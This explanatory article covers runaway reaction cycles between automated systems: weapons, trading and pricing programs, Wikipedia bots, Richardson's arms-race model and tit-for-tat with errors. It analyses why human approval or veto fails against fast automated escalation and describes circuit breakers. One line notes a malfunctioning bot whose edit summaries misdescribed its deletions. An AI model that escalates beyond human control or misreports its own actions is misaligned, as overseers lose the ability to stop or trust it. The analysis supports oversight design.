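# Reaction cycles between opposing automated systems, and why people cannot intervene in time

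## What a reaction cycle between automated systems is

A reaction cycle is a sequence in which each of two systems responds to the other's last action. People produce such cycles without machines, as in price wars and border skirmishes, but usually someone gets tired or frightened and stops. When both sides use software to respond, the exchange can go through hundreds of rounds before anyone looks at a screen. Researchers have studied or feared such cycles in online selling, financial markets, computer networks, weapons and nuclear warning.

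Suppose two countries each keep an automated gun on their own bank of a river. Each gun fires two shells back at the source of every shell that lands. Some advanced defensive weapons already aim automatically at the source of incoming fire, as the physicist Altmann and the international relations scholar Sauer noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Now suppose one gun fires a single shell by accident. The other fires two back, and the first then fires four.

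The reaction rule is the instruction or learned policy that determines one side's next action from what the other side did. Here it is "two for one". The reaction lag is the time between one side's action and the other's reply. Loop gain is the factor by which an action has grown or shrunk after both sides have replied once. Here one shell has become four, so the loop gain is 4. If the loop gain is above 1, the cycle grows; if it is below 1, the cycle dies out; and if it is exactly 1, the cycle continues at the same size until something outside it intervenes. Intervention time is the time people need to notice a cycle, understand it, get the authority to stop it, and do so.

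Loop gain depends on how both systems react. If the same gun, which fires two shells for each one it receives, faces a gun that fires one shell for every three it receives, the gain is two thirds and the shooting gradually stops. An army could therefore know its own reaction rule perfectly and still not know whether its system would form a runaway cycle with a rival's, because that also depends on the rival's software.

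### Speed and gain

Two programs can respond to each other much faster than two sides can exchange shells. Suppose each program replies 20 milliseconds after the other's action, and each reply is 5 per cent stronger than the action before it. The loop gain is then 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10. If a person watching needs 10 seconds to stop the exchange, the programs have time for 500 replies. The last reply would be 1.05^500, or about 40 billion, times as strong as the first action.

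No real system reaches that level, because its resources are limited. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous system could do before a person could correct it. He says it depends on the hazard of the task, the time to correction, the speed of engagements, the weapon's geographic reach and its magazine depth, meaning all the ordnance it carries. In the example, suppose neither side can act at more than a hundred times the strength of the first action. The cycle reaches that limit at the 95th reply, after 1.9 seconds, and then continues at full strength until the stocks are gone. Even a person twice as quick, who needed five seconds, would intervene about three seconds after the cycle reached full strength.

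If each reply is instead 5 per cent weaker than the last, the exchange falls to about 8 per cent of its starting strength after one second, and to less than a hundred-billionth after ten seconds, or 500 replies. Even if it continued forever, all the actions on both sides would add up to only twenty times the first one. The replies come as fast as before and the person still needs ten seconds, but by then the exchange has almost completely died out.

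More generally, let g be the loop gain, a and b the two reaction lags, and T the time people need to intervene. By the time someone steps in, the action has multiplied by roughly g^(T/(a + b)). Halving both lags therefore has the same effect as doubling T. The action grows only if g is greater than 1, and shorter lags then let it grow further before anyone intervenes. With growth of 5 per cent and one reply a day, the same forty-billionfold escalation would take 500 days, which would presumably give people time to stop it.

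A constant gain is a simplification, because real reaction rules have thresholds. A cycle that is fading or holding steady can behave quite differently once it crosses one. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, a 2015 Defense One essay by Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at CNAS, describes a hypothetical case in which two national network defences hack back at each other until the volume of attacks crosses "automatic redlines" and the retaliation spreads to new networks.

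### Where the person's time goes

Ten seconds is an optimistic figure, because noticing the problem can take that long by itself. When the airspeed indicators of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disengaged, and by Scharre's account the pilots had correctly identified the lost indicators eleven seconds later. They then misread the aircraft's behaviour until it was too late, and all 228 people on board died.

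Understanding a fault tends to take far longer than noticing it. The crew of Apollo 13 heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, yet they and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the source of the abnormal instrument readings. Automated systems exchanging one reply every 20 milliseconds would make 51,000 replies in that time. The Apollo 13 fault was unfamiliar and the craft was very complicated, so an operator who has drilled for one particular alarm should do much better. However, an opponent may try to deceive that operator, a difficulty the astronauts did not face.

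The person who understands what is happening may also lack the authority to stop it. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep a role only where a force can tolerate communication delays of up to a few seconds and a few minutes of deliberation. Someone who decides to stop a system must also be able to do so. In 2003 US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, and the operators could disable the system because they had physical access to it. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) contrasts this with a software kill switch, which works only while the communications link is up and the weapon still responds to commands.

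As the systems respond to each other faster, people first lose the time to understand what is happening and get authority to intervene, because those steps take minutes, while noticing a problem and acting on it may take seconds. At some speeds, an operator still has time to switch a system off but not to find out whether she should.

Automation can also help people intervene in time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous systems could shorten the steps by which an incident escalates, but says they could also give people more time and make nuclear escalation less likely. Better sensors, for example, should help people notice an incident sooner. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts automated activity for a set time once a limit is crossed. Detection and the halt are automatic, the authority to halt is settled beforehand, and people can use the pause to understand what is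 happening. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a US research centre, has proposed a military version that would restrict what AI systems may do once a conflict passes a preset intensity.

### Approval, veto, or neither

Scharre distinguishes three forms of human control. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless the supervisor stops it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can watch and step in while it runs.

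When a person must approve each reply, the time they take adds to the reaction lag. If both sides in the example needed ten seconds to approve each reply, the 500 replies would take 83 minutes, which would give people time to reconsider. If the sides took turns, approval on even one side would slow the whole cycle, because the other would have nothing to respond to until that side moved. In a real conflict the other side can keep attacking, so a side that waits for approval may absorb more attacks. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has asked how the United States would respond to a rival whose machines made decisions faster, but badly. Scharre quoted the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and added that senior US officers like to speak of keeping humans in the loop although this "is not actually official US policy".

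Approval can also become a formality, and ten seconds to approve a shot adds very little protection if the operator simply agrees with the machine. In March 2003, a Patriot battery's software mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The battery needed a human's consent to fire, but the operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. Scharre reports that an Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

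The veto is the first form of human oversight to fail as automated systems respond faster. A machine that needs approval waits until a person decides, but one subject only to a veto keeps running while the person thinks, so the veto protects only if the person can decide before the damage is done. Scharre compares it to the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic when the driver isn't paying attention, and calls it "merely the illusion of control". Yet militaries also adopt the veto when speed matters. According to Defense One, at least 30 countries had deployed defensive systems with human-supervised modes by 2015, because missiles and aircraft can arrive too fast and in too great numbers for slower forms of oversight. If nobody can approve or veto its actions, a malfunctioning weapon could keep firing until its magazine is empty.

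### Retaliation, and replies that only look like it

The arithmetic is the same whether or not either system is retaliating. Retaliation means harming the other side in reply because it acted harmfully. Programs feel no resentment, so a program retaliates if its reaction rule makes harm from the other side the trigger for a harmful reply, as the river guns' rules do.

Two trading programs might each have a rule to sell when the price falls. One sells and the price dips, so the other sells and the price dips again. Each loses money because of the other's sales. Neither is retaliating, though it looks like a fight from outside, because their rules respond only to the price, not to the other program or the harm it does. They would have sold in the same way if bad weather in Brazil had lowered the price. Preemption, which means attacking first because one expects to be attacked, isn't retaliation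 either, since the harm that prompts it has not happened and perhaps never would have.

The distinction matters because a remedy that works for one kind of cycle may not work for the other. The threat of retaliation may deter a side from striking, and a side that has been hit back can stop striking and expect the other to stop too. Neither applies to the selling programs, because there is no one to deter and no equivalent of making peace.

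The standard model of useful retaliation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game played many times in which each side gains by defecting once but both do better if both cooperate. With the usual payoffs, a single round looks like this:

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

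A player scores more in that round by defecting, whatever the other side does. Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes which moves do best, because each side can base its next move on the other's last one. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the other side's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates gets 30. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating also does worse, getting 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. When both sides play tit-for-tat, the loop gain is exactly 1, because each defection is answered with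 one of the same size.

In his Defense One essay, Velez-Green used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that people might reach the controls in time and still leave the cycle running, because whichever country stopped hacking back first would be exposed to the other's attacks. This argument depends on the payoffs, which he didn't give. If a few more seconds of one-sided attack would do less harm than continued escalation, the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and whoever reaches the controls first should stop.

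### How the stock-market crash became a "flash war"

The same essay used the phrase "flash war" in April 2015, as did Defense One's other essay on the subject that month. The phrase refers to a hypothetical armed conflict that automated systems start or widen before people can stop it. It plays on "flash crash", the name for the few minutes on 6 May 2010 when US share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent while trading programs reacted to one another. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had already warned in The Daily Beast's *pros and cons killer robots* (2013) that competing autonomous systems "can escalate quickly and unpredictably".

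Scharre did the most to turn the comparison into an argument. He wrote in 2016 that trading firms are unlikely to share their algorithms with competitors, so nobody can foresee how the programs will interact, and they then interact too fast for their supervisors to keep up. Armies would have the same problem, but without a regulator who can impose circuit breakers, as in a stock market. In war, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Altmann and Sauer cited his paper the following year and used the analogy in *Survival*, a journal of strategic studies. They cited the crash and a runaway price on Amazon as evidence that such interactions already happen in civilian life, and concluded that autonomous weapons would make crises between states less stable.

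The analogy with the 2010 crash is better evidence about speed than about gain, meaning whether each side's reactions amplify or damp the other's. The crash showed that programs can react to each other faster than their supervisors can follow, and that a spiral can arise without anyone designing it. But the gain between two armies' weapons depends on their reaction rules, which can't be inferred from market prices. Later writing has mostly repeated the comparison. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a flash war as a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too quick for humans to step in, with the 2010 crash as its precedent, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same parallel.

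The phrase "flash war" is no longer used only in its original sense. Scharre made it the title of a part of his book *Army of None*. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article in the military journal *PRISM* with an imagined flash war between the United States and China in which neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons and the leaders authorise the nuclear exchange themselves.

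## Two bookselling programs and Wikipedia's editing bots

In April 2011 the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen described, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, how two sellers' programs had pushed the price of an out-of-print book above $23 million. A researcher in his laboratory had gone to Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies, offered by the sellers profnath and bordeebook, cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen suspected a joke until he reloaded the page the next day and found both prices close to $2.8 million.

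He kept watching and worked out both reaction rules. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by a loop gain of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and they doubled roughly every three days. Since 1.2684^52 is about 234,000, a 100-dollar book would reach about 23.4 million dollars after 52 rounds, close to the peak of 18 April. The 100-dollar starting price is a guess, but doubling it would shorten the climb by only three rounds. The recorded part of the climb fits this arithmetic closely. Going from $3,536,675.57, bordeebook's price on the second day, to the peak of $23,698,655.93 takes almost exactly eight rounds.

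Eisen presumed that profnath had a copy of the book and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because a seller who always charges more should expect few sales. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had far more good ratings than most sellers, so it could list a copy at a markup, wait for a buyer who trusted it, and then buy profnath's copy to send on. These are an outsider's guesses, but they fit the numbers.

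Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. If a rival had kept its price at $40, profnath would have asked $39.93 and bordeebook $50.82, and those prices would have stayed the same. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have fallen by about a third of 1 per cent a round. To stop the climb against bordeebook's markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21 per cent each time, which no seller trying to be only slightly cheaper would do. Neither seller was retaliating, just as trading programs that sell when a price falls are not retaliating.

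This is the runaway price that Altmann and Sauer cited. It is good evidence that two reasonable rules can together produce a runaway cycle, but poor evidence that machines act too fast for people to intervene, because each round took a day. Anyone at either company who checked the listing weekly would have seen the price multiply by five between visits. Nobody checked, and neither program had what Eisen called "a built-in sanity check". A ceiling of $500, for example, would have stopped the climb from $100 in the seventh round.

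The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the rising prices. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. So bordeebook's program was apparently still running, and intervention by one seller was enough to stop the rise. If the programs had taken turns replying, with one reply every 20 milliseconds, the same two rules would have raised the price from $100 to the peak in about two seconds.

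### Richardson's equations

The booksellers' programs jumped to a new price in a single step, and it cost them nothing to do so. Countries arm gradually and have to pay for it, so an exchange between them can settle even if one of them reacts strongly. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, worked out when it settles, in a model of arms races that he first set down in 1919. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, restate the model as two equations. With some of the letters changed, they are:

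dx/dt = ky − rx + u

dy/dt = mx − sy + v

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The reaction coefficients k and m measure how fast each country builds up in response to the other's arms. The restraint coefficients r and s measure how strongly the cost of each country's own arms holds it back. The constants u and v are standing grievances, which would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

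Suppose the two levels are in balance and country X then adds an extra amount d. Country Y builds up until its own restraint offsets the new threat, that is, until s times its extra arms equals m times d. Its extra arms are then (m/s)d. By the same reasoning, X's response to those arms settles at k/r times their amount. One full round has turned d into (km/rs)d, so the loop gain is km/rs. That is below 1, and the disturbance dies out, exactly when

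rs > km

In words, the product of the restraint coefficients must exceed the product of the reaction coefficients.

Real countries wouldn't take turns like this, but the condition is the same when both adjust continuously. A disturbance then changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is a solution of λ² + (r + s)λ + (rs − km) = 0. Its two real solutions add up to −(r + s) and multiply to rs − km. If rs is larger than km, both solutions are negative and every disturbance fades. If km is larger, one solution is positive, and the arms levels move away from balance at that rate.

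If each restraint coefficient is 0.3 a year, each reaction coefficient is 0.2 and each grievance is 1, both countries settle at an arms level of 10. If the reaction coefficients rise to 0.4, the levels eventually grow at about 10 per cent a year without settling. One country reacting strongly isn't enough to cause this growth. If X's reaction coefficient, k, is 0.6 and Y's, m, is 0.1, X reacts twice as strongly as it restrains itself and Y only a third as strongly, and the pair still settles, like the mismatched river guns. For the booksellers, the corresponding ratios were 1.270589 and 0.9983.

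The grievances affect the level at which a stable pair settles, but they cannot make the pair unstable because they do not appear in the stability condition. Two countries with no hostile intentions can also race. If u and v are both −1, so that each side would rather disarm, and the reaction coefficients are 0.4, the levels balance at 10. Both countries disarm completely if they start at 9, but arm without limit if they start at 11. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent is defensiveness, which in the model means a large k or m rather than a large u or v.

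### What a delay changes

In these equations each country reacts at once. Suppose instead that each reacts to the arms the other had τ years ago, but still feels the cost of its own arms immediately. The growth rate λ then has to satisfy

(λ + r)(λ + s) = km·e^(−2λτ)

At λ = 0 the left side equals rs and the right side equals km. As λ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so whatever the delay, they meet at a positive λ if and only if km is larger than rs. The same comparison of sizes rules out growing oscillations when rs is larger. A longer delay makes the right side fall faster, so the two sides meet at a smaller λ and growth is slower. In the example with reaction coefficients of 0.4, the growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year with no delay to about 7 per cent with a one-year delay and 3.5 per cent with a five-year delay.

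Faria and Martynyuk seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. They reach it because they delay the restraint as well, following an earlier model by Hill. Each country then responds to the burden of the arms it had τ years ago, so it keeps building after it has built enough and keeps cutting after it has cut enough. With restraint coefficients of 0.3 and reaction coefficients of 0.2, the two countries' arms levels settle if there is no delay, and their formula gives a limit of 3.14 years. With any longer delay, each swing is larger than the last. They also found that Hill had set this limit three times too high.

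The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that automated systems should be slowed down with care. Making a program wait before it responds to the other side slows escalation, but if it also has to wait before it reduces its own activity, it may overshoot. Requiring a person to approve every change could cause this overshooting.

### What the model leaves out

The parties in Richardson's model do not reason. He held that people followed "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", and the model's coefficients never change. A government in the model cannot see where the race is heading, bluff, negotiate, or work out that a neighbour's new missiles are meant for somebody else. The equations also don't represent war, since x and y simply go up.

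Richardson called this kind of treatment a caricature. He also accepted that statistics could not settle much when only two of the arms races he considered had ended, in 1914 and 1939. Some later evidence is more favorable. According to *Lewis F Richardson*, a review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the researcher Ron Smith notes that such models describe the military spending of rivals such as India and Pakistan fairly well. This fit does not show that governments react mechanically, because two governments that think hard about each other might produce similar figures.

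Simple programs fit the equations' assumptions better than governments do. As far as Eisen could tell, bordeebook's multiplier stayed the same to six decimal places, wherever the price was heading. Pricing programs that learn fit less well, because they change their own reaction rules as they go. The equations also have no term for somebody at profnath seeing a price of 23 million dollars and stopping the increases.

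### A million reversals on Wikipedia

Eisen had only two prices to watch, and they followed a perfect pattern. Researchers who look for reaction cycles among thousands of programs have to rely on logs, which record what each program did but often not why. Wikipedia is a convenient place to look because it keeps every edit and runs many bots, programs that do repetitive work such as fixing links and removing vandalism. On Wikipedia, a revert is an edit that undoes another editor's work by restoring an earlier version of the page.

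*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2017) counted reverts between bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to about 2010. The researchers identified 1,549 bots and took systematic reverts as a sign of conflict. Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other humans an average of 3 times each. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese edition, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much the bots edited.

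Raw revert counts exaggerate the conflict between bots because bots edit far more than people do. By the study's figures for English Wikipedia, about 0.2 per cent of bot edits reverted another bot, while about 8 per cent of human edits reverted another human. Tsvetkova and colleagues put more weight on the pattern over time. Among pairs of English Wikipedia bots with at least one revert between them, 46 per cent had reverted in both directions, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs. Successive reverts were typically about a month apart for bots, and two minutes, a day or a year apart for humans. Some of the bot exchanges went on for years, and the researchers described them as "sterile 'fights'" between programs built to help.

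Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Estonia to the French one. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that these bots clashed because their owners had no formal way to coordinate and the editions had slightly different naming rules. They believed the conflict had since ended, because in 2013 many editions began taking these links from a central database, Wikidata.

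Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, rebuilt the data and reached a very different conclusion. Both had taken part in Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, so they knew what the bots were for but may also have been inclined to defend Wikipedia. However, they published their code and data, which lets others check their work.

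A dataset covering 2001 to 2016 contains 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia, 561,936 of them to articles. The median time before one bot reverted another's edit to an article was 62 days overall and 138 days on English Wikipedia. In about 94 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. Only 1.5 per cent of the reverts were part of an exchange of more than two reverts.

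The two studies counted different things, so this result need not conflict with the 46 per cent of pairs that had reverted each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia. If one bot undid another's edit on the Estonia page, and the other bot later undid one of the first bot's edits on the Niels Bohr page, the pair counted as having reciprocated. The second revert need not have been a response to the first. A reaction cycle requires one action to prompt the next, so the page-by-page count is more relevant here.

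Geiger and Halfaker then examined individual cases. In 2009 two bots running the same code, Xqbot and DarknessBot, appeared to be in conflict over an old address for the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A human editor had added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and seven months later another editor removed them. Each time, a bot redirected the old address to the current title, and the second repair happened to restore the version that the first had replaced.

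The largest apparent attack was also harmless. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. These were old links between Wikipedia's language editions, which Wikidata had made redundant, and a committee of Wikipedians had approved their removal in advance.

The two researchers sorted the rest by matching the short notes that bots leave with their edits against more than 60 patterns, and checked random samples by hand. Link maintenance of these kinds accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts to articles. The researchers estimated that genuine conflict accounted for no more than 4 per cent, and probably about 0.5 per cent.

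Geiger and Halfaker's lower figure depends on a judgement about the links. Their data contain 30,642 reverts that belonged to a repeated exchange on the same page and came within 180 days, or 5.5 per cent of the reverts to articles. Removing the maintenance work left 3,007. If Tsvetkova and colleagues were right that naming rules set some link bots against each other, some of what Geiger and Halfaker removed would have been conflict. They concede that they could not look as closely at editions other than English. Still, even if all 30,642 were conflicts, they would make up less than a tenth of the reverts between bots.

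### How to tell a conflict from maintenance

Some of the conflicts were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot kept adding links to lists of mathematical topics in a needlessly long format. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update put the long form back. This happened 41 times before anyone raised the problem with the developer, who fixed it. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it should have repaired. AnomieBOT restored them and CyberBot II deleted them again, 41 times in four days on the article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations and 396 times across 15 pages.

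These cases can be separated from the maintenance work by asking whether the two bots would keep reacting to each other if everything else stopped changing. Xqbot and DarknessBot would stop once editors stopped renaming the article. A bot that adds a notice when an administrator locks a page and another that removes it when the lock expires would also stop once the locking stopped, though their edits can look like a long war on a page that is often locked. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have kept changing the same links indefinitely, because no version of the page satisfied both rules. Two programs sustain an exchange by themselves only in cases of this kind. The booksellers' programs are another example, since they could keep raising the book's price without any news about it.

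An exchange can meet the test without being retaliation. FrescoBot would have shortened the same link if a person had typed it, and AnomieBOT repaired broken references whoever had broken them. The loop gain in the bots' exchanges was also about 1, since each edit only undid the last one. That is why Mathbot and FrescoBot could go unnoticed for two and a half years and do almost no damage, while the booksellers' prices rose out of control in weeks. In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already found and resolved the problem.

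A researcher who has only the logs cannot control what else changes while the bots are editing. Quick replies and repeated returns to the same page are useful signs of conflict, but someone still has to check whether anything else changed between edits. The bots' own descriptions of their work can also be misleading. While CyberBot II was deleting references, its edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources".

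## Tit-for-tat when errors occur

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, which undid each other's edits without retaliating, tit-for-tat retaliates by design. It owes much of its reputation to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. People submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the table above (5, 3, 1 and 0). Each program played every other one, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won the first tournament in a field of 14 and the second in a field of 63.

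Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It can fall behind by at most five points, the gap left by one unanswered defection. It won on average score because it cooperated profitably with most of the field and lost little to the rest. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, hitting back when provoked, returning to cooperation afterwards, not trying to outscore the opponent, and being simple, since the working part of Rapoport's program is a single instruction.

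Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 entries to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, with an average of 2.88 points a round, when unbroken cooperation would earn 3. Another 31 per cent went to a program by Otto Borufsen that plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for getting out of long runs of alternating or mutual defection. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries do well in more varied fields or when moves sometimes go wrong.

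In Axelrod's tournaments moves didn't go wrong. A program that chose to cooperate did cooperate, and its opponent saw that it had.

### One error between two players

Suppose two tit-for-tat programs, North and South, are cooperating when an error turns one of North's moves into a defection. The moves below follow an example in Axelrod-Python's *Include noise*, a documentation page for the software library that Knight and colleagues used. C stands for cooperation, D for defection, and an asterisk marks an error.

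| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | C | D* | C | D | C | D | D |
| **South** | C | C | D | C | D | D* | D |
| **North's points** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **South's points** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In round 5 South copies North's defection from round 4, while North copies South's cooperation. In round 6 they swap roles. Each is now retaliating against the other's retaliation, and nothing in either rule would end the exchange. Because the loop gain is 1, the retaliation neither grows nor fades. Each side averages 2.5 points a round while it lasts.

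Only another error can change the pattern. In round 8 North is due to defect and South to cooperate, but South defects by mistake. From then on each copies the other's defection and earns 1 point a round. If North had made the error instead, both would have cooperated and the alternation would have ended. The two errors are equally likely. During mutual defection, a further error makes one side cooperate, which restarts the alternation, so the pair needs at least two lucky errors to return to cooperation.

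A misread move does the same damage one round later. If South mistakes North's cooperation for a defection, South defects in the next round and North retaliates in the round after that.

### A low error rate only delays the damage

The long-run result follows from the copying. North's move in one round is a copy of South's move in the previous round, which was a copy of North's move in the round before that, and so on back to the start. A match therefore consists of two interleaved chains of copies, and in every round each side makes a move from one of them. Suppose each copy comes out wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A move n copies down the chain is cooperative if the number of errors so far is even, and the probability of that is

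½ + ½(1 − 2e)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks to nothing and the probability falls to one half. The two chains don't affect each other, so both sides cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time, and each is the lone defector a quarter of the time. The average payoff is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would also average 2.25 points each per round. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round if they never make errors, but their long-run average falls to 2.25 at any error rate above zero, however small. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) reported that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of error.

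The error rate determines how long the collapse takes. If e, the chance that a given side errs in a round, is 1 in 10,000, the first error by either side comes after about 5,000 rounds on average. That is nearly 14 years at one round a day, but 5 seconds at 1,000 rounds a second. The feud that follows lasts another 5,000 rounds on average before a further error either ends it or turns it into mutual defection. After 20,000 rounds, which take 55 years at the slow pace and 20 seconds at the fast one, the expected payoff has fallen to 2.27.

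So an error rate that two governments exchanging one move a day could reasonably ignore would ruin cooperation between two programs before a person who needed ten seconds to intervene could do so. This calculation assumes that errors come at a fixed rate per move, as misclassifications by software might. If they come at a fixed rate per year instead, like lightning strikes, faster play doesn't bring the first error any sooner, but it does allow more rounds of retaliation before someone steps in.

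The calculation also assumes that both kinds of error are equally likely, which is probably too optimistic, because the designer of a warning system would usually rather have a false alarm than miss an attack. If the programs turned cooperation into defection three times as often as the reverse, each would end up cooperating only a quarter of the time, and the average payoff would be about 1.69. If errors only turned cooperation into defection, the pair would eventually be stuck in mutual defection at 1 point a round.

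### Generous tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat fails because its loop gain is exactly 1, so even a slightly weaker response would let feuds die out. Generous tit-for-tat weakens the response by randomly cooperating after some defections, with probability g each time. It still always answers cooperation with cooperation. Each defection therefore draws retaliation with probability 1 − g, and the average loop gain is (1 − g)².

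How large can g be before the other side can take advantage of it? Suppose an opponent defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gets 5 in the first round. In the next it gets 3 if the generous player forgives it and 0 if not, or 3g on average. If it had cooperated throughout it would have earned 6 over the two rounds. A single defection therefore doesn't pay as long as

5 + 3g ≤ 6, or g ≤ 1/3

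An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it retaliates, an average of 1 + 4g. This average is at most 3 when g is at most one half, so one third is the stricter limit. The calculation assumes a patient opponent that expects the game to continue. Molander similarly found that a player can add some unconditional generosity without exposing itself to exploitation.

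At g = 1/3 the loop gain is 4/9, and an error leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives. At 1,000 rounds a second, the episode ends in about three milliseconds without human intervention. With errors at 1 in 10,000, the pair's long-run average is 2.9997. Forgiving only one defection in ten lowers it to 2.999, so when errors are this rare, a player has little reason to set g near the limit.

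The same reasoning applies when replies are stronger than the actions that provoked them. If each reply is 5 per cent stronger than the last, as with the two programs that answered each other every 20 milliseconds, forgiving one action in ten makes the average reply 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, times as strong as the action it answers. The exchange then shrinks on average, although it still grows during any run of replies without forgiveness.

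Generosity loses points against an opponent that never cooperates. With g at one third, the generous player gets 0.67 points a round from such an opponent, compared with 1 for plain tit-for-tat, and the opponent gets 2.33 instead of 1. The opponent would still have done better by cooperating, but a program with a fixed strategy won't switch.

### Contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Contrite tit-for-tat deals with errors by keeping track of who is in the wrong. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player retaliates only when it is in good standing and the other side is not. If North defects by mistake, South retaliates once, in the next round. North accepts this and cooperates, and both cooperate from then on. A player that always defects gains no more than it would against plain tit-for-tat.

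Under win-stay, lose-shift, which game theorists also call Pavlov, a player repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and changes it if it earned 0 or 1, regardless of who was at fault. After North's mistaken defection, North earns 5 points and defects again, while South earns 0 and switches to defection. Each then earns 1 point, so both switch, and cooperation resumes. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reports that the rule did better than tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations, where successful rules spread and new ones arise by mutation.

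With Axelrod's payoffs, though, win-stay, lose-shift gives no protection against deliberate defection. North got 5 points and then 1 after its mistake, for a total of 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. North could therefore repeat the defection on purpose without losing anything, while South would get 1 point from each such pair of rounds instead of 6. Against an opponent that always defects, the rule cooperates every other round and averages half a point per round.

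The table compares the rules. The middle column shows the total points North and South lose after one mistaken defection, including the round of the error, if both use the same rule. The last column shows the average points per round that a permanent defector would get.

| Rule | Points lost by the pair after one error | Permanent defector's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 a round until another error | 1 |
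| **Generous, g = 1/3** | 3 on average | 2.33 |
| **Contrite** | 2 | 1 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 5 | 3 |

Contrition looks best on these figures, but they assume that both sides use the same rule. Suppose North is contrite and South plays plain tit-for-tat. If North errs, it accepts South's retaliation and the feud ends. If South errs, North retaliates, South copies the retaliation, and the same alternating retaliation as before begins. Unlike a generous player, which can end any feud, North can end only those it started.

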